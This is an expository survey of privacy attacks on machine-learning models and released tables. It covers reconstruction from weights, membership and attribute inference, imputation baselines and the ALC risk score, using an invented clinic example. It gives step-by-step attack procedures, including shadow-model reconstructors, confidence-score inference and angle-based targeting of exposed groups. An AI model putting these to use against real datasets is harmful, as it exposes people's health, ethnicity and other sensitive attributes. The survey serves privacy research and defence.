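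Some attackers interfere before training starts. Organisations often download a pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own records. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, show that someone who has tampered with the downloaded weights can reconstruct individual fine-tuning records. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* goes further and lets the attacker design the distribution that the training records come from.

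### Knowing every record but one

The informed adversary of Balle and colleagues has every training record except the target, along with the released weights and the training algorithm. Against simple models, this attacker needs only arithmetic. Logistic regression multiplies each field by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the sum into a probability. A patient's error is the predicted probability minus the true outcome (1 or 0). In the plain version of the method, the best weights make the errors add up to zero over all patients, both on their own and when each error is multiplied by the patient's age or any other field.

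Suppose the attacker computes totals for the 999 patients other than Dev, leaving postcodes aside. The errors sum to 0.1, errors times age to 2.4, errors times medicines to 0, and errors times diabetes (1 for "yes") to 0.1. Dev's row has to cancel all four totals. Dev's error is therefore −0.1, and dividing the other three totals by 0.1 shows that Dev is 24, takes no medicines and has diabetes. The negative error also means that Dev was readmitted, with a predicted probability of 0.9. Balle and colleagues prove that this kind of calculation works for a broad family of models, including linear and ridge regression. It works equally well whether or not the model overfits (does much better on its training data than on new cases).

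This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, so Balle and colleagues train a second network, the reconstructor, to infer training data from the trained model. The attack has three steps.

1. Collect a pool of other images. For each one, train a shadow model on the known records plus that image.
2. Train the reconstructor on the resulting pairs, so that it takes a shadow model's weights as input and outputs the image that was added.
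3. Feed the released model's weights to the reconstructor, which outputs a guess at the missing record.

The attack was tested on two image classifiers. The first had about 8,000 weights and was trained on MNIST handwritten digits, 10,000 of which the attacker knew. The second had about 55,000 weights and was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, 5,000 of which the attacker knew. The attack counted as successful if the reconstructed image had a lower average squared pixel error than the most similar image the attacker already had.

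| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image already held | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstruction from the weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Reconstruction from the model's output scores only | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Reconstruction without knowing the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack needed about 8,000 shadow models for the digits and 10,000 for the photographs before it beat the images the attacker already held. Drawing the pool from a related collection of photographs with different classes worked almost as well. Knowing the starting weights matters far more than the source of the pool. Training begins from random weights, and an attacker who didn't know them failed even with five million shadow models. This is less of an obstacle when the developer fine-tunes a public model, because anyone can download the starting weights.

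This threat model covers only one record, because the attacker already has all the others. The reconstructor therefore outputs a single image. Balle and colleagues report averages over 1,000 targets, but they trained a separate model for each target, so the averages don't show that anyone could recover 1,000 records from one model.

### When more than one record is missing

If two patients are missing from the attacker's copy of the clinic's table, the regression attack fails. The four totals that must cancel give only four equations for eight unknowns: two ages, two counts of medicines, two diabetes entries and two outcomes. Many different pairs of patients would fit. For this reason, Balle and colleagues expect reconstructing several targets to be much harder.

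The count is more favorable to the attacker if only the diabetes entries are missing. The attacker can then compute what each patient would contribute to the totals with and without diabetes, and look for the combination that makes the totals zero. Twenty patients have about a million possible combinations, which a laptop can check. If the published weights are precise enough, usually only one combination will fit, although nobody could tell apart two patients whose other entries are all identical. Missing one field from many records may therefore be a smaller handicap than missing two whole records.

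For whole records, more weights give the attacker more equations. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, argue that an entire training set becomes recoverable once the number of weights is well above $d\times n$, where $n$ is the number of records and $d$ the number of values in each. Their theory covers two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. They tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of 3,072 values each, about 307,000 unknowns in all. A model with as few as 100 weights could memorise the labels, but the attack could not recover the photographs until the number of weights approached the number of unknowns. With ten times as many weights as unknowns, it recovered all 100 photographs without the attacker knowing any of them beforehand.

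By the same count, Balle and colleagues' 55,000-weight classifier has enough weights to determine about 18 of its 5,000 training photographs. This is only a rough guide. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) finds that the number of good reconstructions rises with the ratio of weights to unknowns, but a high ratio doesn't guarantee success. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), the attack recovered only some of the 5,000 photographs used to train a network, even though the network had at least twice as many weights as there were unknowns. Knowing the starting weights can matter too. The attack in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) needs no other training records, but it uses the change in the weights during training.

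An attacker with fewer records can also gain more from a model than an informed adversary does. Someone who holds 999 of the clinic's records can already see the general pattern that reveals information about Ana, while an outsider has to learn it from the model. The outsider never ends up more certain than the informed adversary, but the model's release may increase the outsider's certainty by much more. Tests that measure only the informed adversary's gain don't capture this larger increase.

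*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) allows any number of unknown targets and lets the attacker know or even choose the rest of the training set. It bounds how many of the targets' hidden values the attacker can guess correctly under differential privacy. For fifty yes/no values, each with even odds beforehand, the bound at ε = 1 is about 37 correct guesses on average, compared with 25 by chance. The bound requires the hidden values to be independent given what the attacker knows beforehand, so it doesn't cover siblings who share a genetic condition.

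The table shows how much an attacker has recovered under each threat model. The results come from different data and are based on different definitions of recovery, so they can't be used to rank the threat models.

| What the attacker has | Attack | Largest set of records recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A synthetic table and the targets' known attributes | Golob and colleagues | One hidden value at a time, with errors, for each of 1,000 people |
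| Weights, starting weights and all other records | Balle and colleagues | One |
| Gradients from joint training | Deep-Leakage, tested by Wen and colleagues | The few records behind one gradient |
| Weights only, many more than there are unknowns | Iurada and colleagues | All 100 photographs |
| The full structure of a random forest | *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* | The whole table |
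| Queries and a few poisoned records | Tramèr and colleagues, targeted | One per batch of poison (membership or one attribute) |
| Queries and half the training data | Tramèr and colleagues, untargeted | Membership of all other records, with errors |
| A pretrained model they have tampered with | Feng and Tramèr | Individual fine-tuning records |
| A data distribution of their own design | *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* | A constant share of the training set, in theory |

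### Are these attackers realistic?

Domingo-Ferrer argues that most privacy attacks on machine learning would fail outside the laboratory, and that defences that reduce accuracy may often be unnecessary. Balle and colleagues call their own adversary unrealistic. They chose it to prove safety, because if someone with nearly the whole training set can't recover a record, nobody with less of it can. Such a proof is useful even if no such attacker exists, but a successful attack under the same assumptions is weak evidence of what would happen to a real clinic.

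Worst-case models also leave out things a data holder needs to know. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), a classification of practical attackers, notes that differential privacy most naturally limits membership inference, although membership is not always sensitive. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds of guessing membership correctly is right at most 73 per cent of the time. Swanberg and colleagues observe that a data holder can't tell from that figure alone how many people's records someone could partly reconstruct. We therefore have to judge each of Domingo-Ferrer's objections separately, against attacks that assume less.

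Domingo-Ferrer first argues that few training sets include a whole population, so a record that matches the target may belong to somebody else. If a training set does include everyone, membership is already known. Jebreel and colleagues looked at the datasets behind the most cited membership attacks and found that none covered its population. Incomplete coverage rules out certainty, but many attackers don't need it. An insurer, for example, can act on a 95 per cent probability. Attackers may also know from another source that the target is in the data, as Sweeney did.

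Domingo-Ferrer also requires that everyone who shares the target's known attributes have the same hidden value. If the table contains two 24-year-olds from Dev's postcode and only one has diabetes, the attacker can't tell which is Dev. Data holders can enforce such variety. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs Dev's diagnosis in particular, but less so for one who has a list of 1,000 people and can pick out the groups whose members share a hidden value. Even if only 49 of a group's 50 members have diabetes, the attacker can be 98 per cent confident that any given member has it. Knowing more attributes makes the groups smaller, though Jebreel and colleagues object that researchers often assume an implausible amount of background knowledge. That objection doesn't apply to attacks on weights or random forests that need no known attributes.

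On membership tests, the critics set four conditions. Jebreel and colleagues put numbers on them:

- The model's accuracy on training data exceeds its accuracy on new data by at most 10 percentage points.
- Its accuracy on new data is within 5 per cent of the best available.
- At least 95 per cent of the people flagged are members, when one candidate in ten is.
- The attack is affordable, which in their scheme counts against any method that trains several extra models.

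Domingo-Ferrer reports that none of the attacks reviewed met all four conditions. The poisoned test on CIFAR-10 meets the third, at 98 per cent, and Tramèr and colleagues found that poisoning also reduces the need for shadow models. But the attacker must be able to tamper with the training data, and many can't. Avoiding overfitting is not a complete defence. Jebreel and colleagues accept that some records remain exposed in models that don't overfit, and Balle and colleagues' networks met the first condition, with gaps of less than 1 point on digits and 5 on photographs. The second condition is a bigger problem for Balle and colleagues' results, because their photograph classifier was right only about 40 per cent of the time, and nobody would deploy it.

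Domingo-Ferrer also considers property inference mostly harmless to individuals. This is true for a single statistic over a large table, but not when an attacker can collect many statistics about overlapping groups. Dinur and Nissim showed that a database could be rebuilt this way.

Domingo-Ferrer divides reconstruction attacks into two kinds. One tests candidate records for membership, which takes a lot of computation. The other inverts gradients, which works only if the attacker sees gradients during training, and in practice that means federated learning. This division leaves out attacks that use only the finished model, such as Iurada and colleagues' attack and the one that solves for a random forest's training table. Neither attacker sees gradients from training or tests a list of candidates.

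A harder objection is that real attackers, unlike researchers, can't compare a reconstruction with the true record, and a convincing picture may be wrong. When Balle and colleagues trained the digit classifier with strong differential privacy, the reconstructor produced realistic digits that were nothing like the target. Attackers who solve equations can at least check whether their candidates account for the released weights. Iurada and colleagues prove that, in their setting and with enough weights, candidates that reproduce the internal features of all the training records must each lie close to a real record. The attacker can't fully verify that condition, but a close fit to hundreds of thousands of weights is much better evidence than a plausible image.

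Domingo-Ferrer also points out that several different tables may fit the same published statistics, so the attacker can't know which is real. The attacker then can't determine the whole table, but can still learn any entries that are the same in every table that fits. Suppose two tables fit, and Carla has diabetes in one and Dev has it in the other. If Ana has diabetes in both, the attacker learns her diagnosis.

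## Inferring a hidden value, and how much of it is good guessing

Attackers can rarely deduce a hidden value with certainty, as in Ana's case. More often they use the model to help guess each person's value, and many of those guesses would have been just as good without it.

### Inserting a value and querying the model

In the basic attack, the attacker submits a person's record once for each value the hidden attribute could take, as with Dev's diabetes entry, and picks the value whose prediction best matches the true outcome. The attacker must therefore know the outcome, which at the clinic is whether the patient was readmitted. A yes/no attribute takes two queries per person, so 2,000 queries cover all 1,000 patients. Versions of the attack differ mainly in how they measure the match between prediction and outcome.

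Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, attacked the warfarin model with a rule that also takes into account how common each value is. In its simplest form, with only one attribute missing, the attacker chooses

$$\hat t=\arg\max_{t}\ \Pr[t]\cdot\Pr[\,y \mid \text{the model predicts } f(v,t)\,],$$

where $v$ stands for the known attributes, $t$ for a possible hidden value, $f(v,t)$ for the model's prediction and $y$ for the true outcome. The second factor measures how often people who get that prediction turn out to have outcome $y$. If other attributes are missing too, the attacker tries every combination and adds up the products for each value of $t$.

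Suppose one patient in ten has diabetes. Of the patients the clinic's model predicts will be readmitted, 80 per cent are, and of those it predicts won't be, 10 per cent are. Dev, who has diabetes, was readmitted. If the attacker enters "yes" for diabetes in Dev's record, the model predicts readmission, so "yes" scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the attacker enters "no", the model predicts no readmission, so "no" scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The attacker chooses "no" because it scores higher, and is wrong because diabetes is rare enough to outweigh the model's evidence.

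The same thing happens with real data. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Shagufta Mehnaz and colleagues tried this rule on a neural network that predicts how happy people are in their marriages. The hidden attribute was whether each person had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Of the 15,235 people in the training set, 3,017 had said yes. The rule predicted yes for six people, and one of those predictions was correct.

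Mehnaz and colleagues therefore leave out the population rates and use the model's confidence scores. Their rule has three cases:

- If only one inserted value leads to a correct prediction, choose that value.
- If several do, choose the one with the highest confidence.
- If none does, choose the one with the lowest confidence, since the model is least committed to its mistake there.

The table applies the rule to three patients. Eli is a new one, and all the scores are invented.

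| Patient | True outcome | Prediction with "no" inserted | Prediction with "yes" inserted | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | readmitted | not readmitted (0.95) | readmitted (0.90) | yes |
| Ana | readmitted | readmitted (0.70) | readmitted (0.85) | yes |
| Eli | not readmitted | readmitted (0.60) | readmitted (0.80) | no |

When the model has only two possible outcomes, the attacker in all three cases simply chooses the value that gives the true outcome the highest score. For Eli, "not readmitted" scores 0.40 with "no" and 0.20 with "yes", so the attacker chooses "no".

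Dev's case needs only labels, not confidence scores. Mehnaz and colleagues use this to attack services that hide the scores. The attacker collects everyone for whom just one value leads to a correct prediction, treats those values as true, and trains a second classifier on them to infer the value for everyone else. The people collected this way can be far more exposed than average. One attacked model was a decision tree trained on 331 survey responses to predict how people like their steak. The confidence-score attack inferred the right age band for 47 per cent of all respondents, while always guessing the most common band would have been right for 28 per cent. The label-only attack was right for 96 per cent of the 75 people for whom only one age band gave a correct prediction.

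### A rule of thumb that does as well as the attack

In another test, Mehnaz and colleagues used a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year to infer whether the people in its training set were married. The training set was a census table of 35,222 people, 52 per cent of them single. The confidence-score attack was right about 70.3 per cent of the time over the whole table, which looks like a large leak, since guessing "single" for everyone would be right 52 per cent of the time.

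The published counts suggest that the attack in effect assumed that high earners are married and everyone else is single. It answered "married" for 8,678 of the 8,773 high earners and for only 230 of the 26,449 others. Anyone applying that rule without the model would have been right 70.1 per cent of the time, using only the person's income bracket, which the attack requires anyway. The attack also worked equally well on people outside the training set.

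To see how general this is, Jayaraman and Evans compared several attacks with imputation, the standard statistical technique for filling in missing data. Their imputation baseline is a neural network trained on other people's complete records. It predicts the hidden field from the known ones without using the target model. They used data on 1.7 million people from the 2019 US census survey and 925,000 patients from 441 Texas hospitals.

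Imputation guessed race correctly for 82 per cent of the census records, compared with 78 per cent for always naming the most common race and 6 per cent for the confidence-score attack. Because that attack ignores population rates, it finds some rare values but also assigns them to people who don't have them. When Jayaraman and Evans multiplied the model's confidence by the imputed probability, accuracy rose to 83 per cent. Across four tests of this kind, the combined attack beat imputation by between one and five percentage points, so the model adds some accuracy, but most of it comes from knowing the population.

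### Naming a hundred patients

An attacker who wants to find members of a minority can make guesses about only some of the candidates. Jayaraman and Evans call this goal sensitive value inference. The attacker scores each candidate by how likely they are to have the sensitive value, then names those with the highest scores.

In the main experiment, Jayaraman and Evans trained a neural network on the records of 50,000 Texas patients to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker had partial records for 10,000 of these patients and picked the 100 who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. About 28 per cent of the patients were Hispanic, so picking at random would give a precision of about 0.28. The researchers also gave the attacker varying numbers of complete records from other patients, called auxiliary records.

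They also introduced a white-box attack, which reads the values of individual neurons inside the network. The attacker sets the ethnicity entry to "Hispanic" in every auxiliary record and runs the records through the network. Because that entry is now the same for everyone, any neuron that still separates the patients who really are Hispanic from the rest must be responding to other parts of the record. The attacker selects the ten neurons that separate them best. To score a candidate, the attacker sets the ethnicity in the candidate's record to "Hispanic" and averages the values of those ten neurons, giving the better ones more weight.

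| Basis for choosing the 100 names | 5,000 auxiliary records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Confidence scores alone (black-box) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Confidence scores and imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Neurons alone (white-box) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Neurons and imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

An attacker with 5,000 auxiliary records gains nothing measurable from the model, since the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 is smaller than the variation between runs. With 50 auxiliary records, imputation does slightly worse than picking names at random, while the white-box attack gets half the names right. Black-box access raised the precision of an attacker with 50 records from 0.24 to 0.33, which is barely above chance. The model therefore helps outsiders who know little about the population, mainly if they can see its weights.

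Auxiliary records from the wrong population can weaken imputation, much as having too few records can. When all 5,000 auxiliary records came from the 266 smallest hospitals, where fewer patients are Hispanic, the precision of imputation fell from 0.62 to 0.44, while the neurons alone still gave 0.49. The neurons had a larger advantage on the census table, where the attacker looked for Asian people, about 6 per cent of the records. With 500 auxiliary records, the neurons gave a precision of 0.82, against 0.25 for imputation. That baseline is unstable, however, since imputation did better with 50 records (0.55) than with 500.

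The model also exposed some people whom imputation would have missed. Even with 5,000 auxiliary records, an average of 76 Texas patients were rated probably not Hispanic by imputation but very likely Hispanic by the neurons, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. To test whether the model had memorised these patients, Jayaraman and Evans removed the 39 from the training set and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed. Roughly 11 other people became exposed, so part of the change among the original 39 may reflect the randomness of retraining. Most of what the neurons reveal about these patients therefore comes from a pattern that the attacker's imputation model had not picked up.

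### Three tests of where a correct guess comes from

Suppose half of the clinic's patients answer "yes" to a yes/no question, and an attack infers the answer correctly for 70 per cent of all the patients. An auditor can compare the 70 per cent with several other figures, and each comparison measures something different.

One baseline is the same attack's accuracy on people outside the training set, which Golob and colleagues used. If an attack is right for 70 per cent of people in the training set and 66 per cent of people outside it, memorisation accounts for the 4-point difference. In their 2014 warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues inferred which of three variants of a gene called VKORC1 each patient carried. Always guessing the most common variant is right 36 per cent of the time, and their attack improved on that by up to 22 points. But it was only 3 points more accurate for the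 2,644 patients in the training set than for patients held out of it. Francis and Wagner argue that the held-out patients were the better baseline and that Fredrikson and colleagues therefore drew the wrong conclusion about the model's risk. The 3-point gap is small but real, since a gap persisted across 100 different splits of the data.

This comparison leaves out any pattern the model reveals, however sensitive. The gap is also an average, so it can be small even when the model has memorised a handful of patients' records.

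The auditor can instead randomise the sensitive values. Before training, they replace each patient's diabetes entry with the result of a coin flip, then attack the resulting model. No pattern can predict a coin flip, so an attacker without the model is right half the time, and any accuracy clearly above that must come from the training records. Francis and Wagner point out that Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack needed no estimate of a baseline because its hidden values were random bits. The planted PIN that Salem and colleagues describe relies on the same idea.

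The drawback is that the test uses a model trained on coin flips, which is not the model the clinic will release. In the real table, diabetes helps predict readmission, so using that column can improve the model's predictions. A random column contains only noise, which the model may ignore or memorise row by row. The test therefore shows how readily this kind of model memorises an arbitrary fact, but real diagnoses could leak more or less than the coin flips do.

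Comparing an attack with an imputation baseline, which guesses the hidden value without the model, measures how much the model helps the attacker. The gain depends on what other data the attacker has. If the attack is right 70 per cent of the time, the model adds 15 points for someone who could reach 55 per cent using a small survey, but only 5 for someone who could reach 65 per cent using a large one. A weak baseline makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The 36 per cent baseline in the warfarin study, for example, ignores the patient's age, race and other attributes the attacker knew.

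Francis and Wagner use the strongest baseline they can. They remove the target from the original data, train the best available predictor on everyone else's true records, and use its guess. No real attacker has those records, but the baseline is meant to capture what anyone could infer about the target from other people, so that only information specific to the target counts as a loss of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans instead give the baseline only as much data as the attacker has. The two choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attack. An outsider who goes from 24 correct names in a hundred to 50 has gained a lot, but if a predictor trained on nearly the whole hospital table does as well, which it might, Francis and Wagner would measure no loss.

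### Scoring attackers who decline to answer

Francis and Wagner also address the problem with average accuracy that attacks X and Y illustrated. The attacker attaches a confidence to each guess and answers only above a threshold. Each threshold gives a precision $P$ and a recall $R$, which in their usage is the share of targets that the attacker answers for, whether rightly or wrongly. They combine the two into one score, the precision-recall coefficient (PRC), and then measure how far the attack closes the gap between the baseline and perfection, which they call the anonymity loss coefficient (ALC):

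$$\mathrm{PRC}=\left(1-\left(\frac{\log_{10}R}{\log_{10}R_{\min}}\right)^{3}\right)P,\qquad \mathrm{ALC}=\frac{\mathrm{PRC}_{\text{attack}}-\mathrm{PRC}_{\text{baseline}}}{1-\mathrm{PRC}_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The suggested value of $R_{\min}$ is 0.0001, so an attack that can answer for only one person in 10,000 gets almost no credit. Above that value, recall has little effect on the score unless it is very small. Both the attack and the baseline use whichever threshold gives the best score.

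Attack X makes a guess for every person and is right 60 per cent of the time, so its PRC is 0.60. The baseline is a coin flip, with a PRC of 0.50, which gives X a loss score of 0.20. Attack Y makes guesses for only 50 people in 1,000, with 98 per cent precision. Because its recall is only 0.05, its PRC is about 3 per cent lower than its precision, at 0.95, and its loss score is 0.89. The published method uses the midpoint of a confidence interval instead of the raw precision, which lowers Y's score to about 0.83. Francis and Wagner would treat X's score as safe because it is below 0.5, and Y's as serious because it is above 0.75.

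This measure was compared with the usual one, which scores accuracy over everyone and takes its baseline from the same attack run on data without the target. The tests used nine public tables with 20 per cent of the values swapped at random. Out of 8,883 attacks, this measure flagged 2,264, or about 25 per cent, that the usual measure had rated safe. Much of the difference comes from letting the attacker decline to answer. Even with the stronger baseline, a measure that forced an answer for every target missed about 17 per cent of the attacks.

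In those figures, the older measure counts as wrong wherever the two disagree, but no independent record of harm exists to show which is right. The thresholds and the weights on precision and recall are also judgement calls. When 80 per cent of the values were swapped, every attack counted as safe under both measures, so the choice of measure matters most for data with moderate protection.

### Fourteen attacks on thirteen kinds of release

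The broadest comparison of attacks on released tables comes from Golob and colleagues, who won the 2025 Collaborative Research Cycle, a NIST programme in which teams attack tables that others have tried to anonymise. They tested 14 attacks against 13 methods of producing a table, on five datasets covering census records, housing, businesses and health. Their simplest attacks are imputation, in which the attacker trains an ordinary classifier on the released table to predict a hidden column from the known ones, then applies it to the target.

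Elaborate attacks gained little over simple ones. The best attack, a new one called CoBP-RA, guesses each hidden field separately and then adjusts the guesses to fit together. If a person's likely occupation and likely working hours seldom occur together among similar people in the released table, the attack uses the more confident guess to correct the other. On a census table of 10,000 people, CoBP-RA averaged 28.2 out of 100 on the score that gives extra weight to rare values. A random forest that guessed each field separately averaged 26.5, and always guessing the most common value scored about 10.5.

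The method that produced the table mattered far more than the choice of attack. The same random forest scored 16.0 against MST, a differentially private generator, at its strictest setting (ε = 0.1), and 52.3 against cell suppression, which leaves many real rows in place. A data holder can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a different method, whichever attack is used later.

Lowering ε also helps, but only within a certain range. For MST on the same table, the random forest's score changed as follows:

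| ε | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 16.0 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 25.4 |

Golob and colleagues found the same flattening near ε = 10 in all six differentially private generators they tested. Averaged over three attacks on the census table, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 added between 5.7 and 11.4 points to the score, depending on the generator. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points. They attribute this to each generator preserving only certain relations between columns. Once the noise is low enough to reveal those relations, reducing it further gives the attacker little more information. This pattern was measured in generators of one broad type and is not guaranteed. Membership inference against two of the same generators keeps improving up to ε = 1,000.

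In the comparison with held-out people described above, which tests for memorisation, only three methods showed a clear gap: the diffusion model TabDDPM, cell suppression and rank swapping. Rank swapping exchanges values between real rows, and the attack on it scored 13.1 points higher on training records than on held-out people. None of the differentially private generators had a gap distinguishable from zero, even at ε = 1,000. For most synthetic tables, successful attacks therefore rely almost entirely on inference from patterns in the data.

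Scores varied widely between people. Against TabDDPM, the random forest's average score was 3.4 times higher for the tenth of people with the most unusual known attributes than for everyone else. It was 7 times higher for American Indians and Alaska Natives, who made up about 1 per cent of the table, than for white people. Few synthetic rows resemble a person with a rare combination of attributes, and those that do tend to derive from that person's own record.

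Golob and colleagues say cell suppression has the opposite effect, putting the majority at risk, but their own figures fit that description poorly. Suppression did protect the smallest groups, whose rows it mostly deletes. However, Black people scored 61.0 and white people 29.8, and people with unusual attributes were still 2.3 times as exposed as the rest. Under MST, risk was spread fairly evenly.

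The attack's success also depends on which attributes the attacker knows, more than on how many. Going from three known attributes to six more than doubled the random forest's score on the census table, from 12.5 to 28.0, while going from six to ten added only 2.7 points. Six facts about a person's work and habits were more useful than six demographic facts, although demographic facts were more useful in the health data.

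The study leaves out attacks that exploit several targets jointly, so a table with a low score could still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses a whole list of people at once.

### Is it a breach to infer a pattern and apply it to thousands of people?

Most of the successful guesses in these studies would have succeeded even if the person had never been in the data. By Dwork and Roth's reasoning about the smoking study, these guesses are not leaks. Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, who similarly considers learning the patterns behind such guesses to be simply science.

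The warfarin study shows why this view matters in practice. VKORC1 affects how much warfarin a patient needs, so the model uses it, and a dose therefore reveals something about the gene. If every inference from such a pattern counts as a breach, no accurate dosing model can avoid one. Fredrikson and colleagues retrained the model with differential privacy. At ε = 1, their attack was only about 5 points better than guessing the most common variant. But in simulated clinical trials, models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by up to 26 per cent compared with the standard fixed starting dose. The noise had hidden the pattern from both the attacker and the doctors.

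The opposing argument is that someone who loses a job because an employer correctly inferred their diagnosis is no better off if the inference came from a pattern rather than a memorised record. Jayaraman and Evans quote Graham Cormode's position that a release poses a privacy risk if it allows more accurate inferences about individuals, whether or not their records were in it. They add that people can avoid memorisation by withholding their data, but can do nothing to avoid inference from a pattern.

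This argument gets stronger as the number of people grows. The 3-point gap in the warfarin study amounts to about 80 extra correct guesses among the 2,644 training patients, while the pattern works for anyone who takes warfarin and whose dose and medical background the attacker can find out, which could be millions of people. An attacker who names 10,000 people with a precision of 0.5 also makes 5,000 wrong guesses, and those people may be treated as having a condition they don't have.

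Jayaraman and Evans argue that much depends on whether the attacker already knew the pattern. Anyone can guess without a model that high earners are often married, so withholding a model that reflects this pattern protects no one. In the Texas experiment, by contrast, the hospital model roughly doubled the number of correct names for an attacker with 50 auxiliary records. That seems to be a privacy harm caused by releasing the model.

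The distinction affects which remedies are worth trying. In the Texas experiment, deleting the exposed patients' records did little to protect them. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 did no better, because its guarantee doesn't cover patterns shared across many records. The white-box attack stayed about as precise, while the model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46 to 30 per cent. Keeping the weights private would have helped more, because an attacker with only the confidence scores and 50 auxiliary records did little better than chance.

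## Finding the records for which inference is reliable

An attacker who has only confidence scores may do badly on average and still be right about most people in some groups. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Mehnaz and colleagues' label-only attack on a neural network correctly inferred marital status for 85.9 per cent of the women in the training set but only 62.4 per cent of the men. To answer only for the exposed people, as in attack Y, an attacker needs a way to tell which guesses are reliable without knowing the true values.

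Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz (2023), in *Model Inversion Attack with Least Information*, examined several possible reasons for these differences between groups but found no consistent one. Two years later, in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Ehsanul Kabir, Lucas Craig and Shagufta Mehnaz identified a factor that the attacker can estimate: the correlation, within each group, between the sensitive attribute and the outcome the model predicts. They trained models on the 2019 US census survey to predict income, and attacked them to infer marital status. By choosing which records to train on, they gradually strengthened the correlation for women and weakened it for men over nine training sets. The attacks' accuracy rose for women and fell for men.

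### Comparing groups by an angle

Suppose that in postcode 4051 most of the clinic's readmitted patients have diabetes and most of the others don't. A model trained on these patients becomes more confident of readmission when the diabetes entry is "yes" and less confident when it is "no". In postcode 4055, where diabetes and readmission are only weakly correlated, the entry has little effect on the model's prediction. The attacker can detect this difference between postcodes in four steps.

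1. Submit each patient's record once with each possible value, and note the model's confidence each time. The result is the confidence matrix, with one row for each patient and one column for each inserted value.
2. Keep only the patients whose outcome the model predicts correctly whichever value is inserted.
3. Plot each of these patients as a point, with the "no" score on the horizontal axis and the "yes" score on the vertical axis. Within each postcode, fit one regression line to the readmitted patients and another to the rest.
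4. Measure the angle between the two lines, which Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz call the angular difference.

In this invented example, each line passes through just two patients. A real attacker would fit it to many more.

| Postcode | True outcome | First patient ("no", "yes") | Second patient ("no", "yes") | Slope | Angle from horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4051 | readmitted | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.25 | 14° |
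| 4051 | not readmitted | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.60 | 4.00 | 76° |
| 4055 | readmitted | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.90 | 42° |
| 4055 | not readmitted | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.64, 0.60 | 1.11 | 48° |

The lines are 62 degrees apart in 4051 and 6 degrees apart in 4055. The attacker therefore trusts guesses about patients in 4051 more, even without knowing whether any of them has diabetes.

The attacker uses the slopes rather than the average difference between the two scores, which would be simpler, because the model is nearly certain about many patients whatever value the attacker inserts. These patients would make the average similar in all groups, whereas the slopes depend more on the patients about whom the model is less sure. If the hidden attribute has more than two values, the attacker draws the lines in more dimensions, and if the model has more than two outcomes, the attacker averages the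 angle over all pairs of lines.

To test the ranking, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz divided the census records into 51 groups by state and gave each group a different correlation, from 0 to −0.50 in steps of 0.01. Ranking the states by angle closely matched ranking them by the attacks' actual success, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for the confidence-score attack and 0.91 for the label-only attack, where 1 is a perfect match. An attacker who instead ranked the states by trying the attack on other census records with known answers got a rank correlation close to zero. This comparison favors the angle, because the researchers had planted the differences between states in the training set and the other records didn't contain them. It does show that a model can reveal facts about groups in its training data that nobody could learn from the wider population.

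On the Texas hospital data, with ten groups and sex as the hidden attribute, the rank correlation was about −0.92, so the ranking was almost exactly reversed. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz count this as a success because a reversed ranking contains the same information. But an attacker who can't check any answers has to know which end of the ranking is more reliable. The ranking probably reversed because the planted correlations were positive in the hospital data and negative in the census data. If so, the attacker could correct for it by checking which inserted value raises the model's confidence in each outcome.

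### Choosing whom to attack

The attacker next decides what share of the table to attack, say a tenth, and looks for the most exposed subset of that size. Checking every subset would take far too long, so Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz propose two shortcuts.

In the single-attribute search, the attacker groups the records by each known attribute in turn and computes the angle for every group. The attribute with the widest range of angles best separates exposed people from the rest. If that attribute is occupation, the attacker adds everyone in the most exposed occupation to the subset, then everyone in the next most exposed, until the subset is large enough.

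The nested search combines several attributes. For each attribute, the attacker selects the groups with the largest angles that together make up about half the table. The attacker then keeps only the people who are in the riskier half on every attribute. If the attributes are unrelated, two leave roughly a quarter of the table and three leave roughly an eighth. The attacker adds groups from the last attribute one at a time to reach the chosen size.

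Both searches can work from a random sample of the records. A query budget, *q*, sets the sample size. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz report no value for *q*. If an attacker ranked the groups using a tenth of the table and then attacked a different tenth, inferring a yes/no attribute would take 0.4 queries per person in the table, compared with 2 for attacking everyone.

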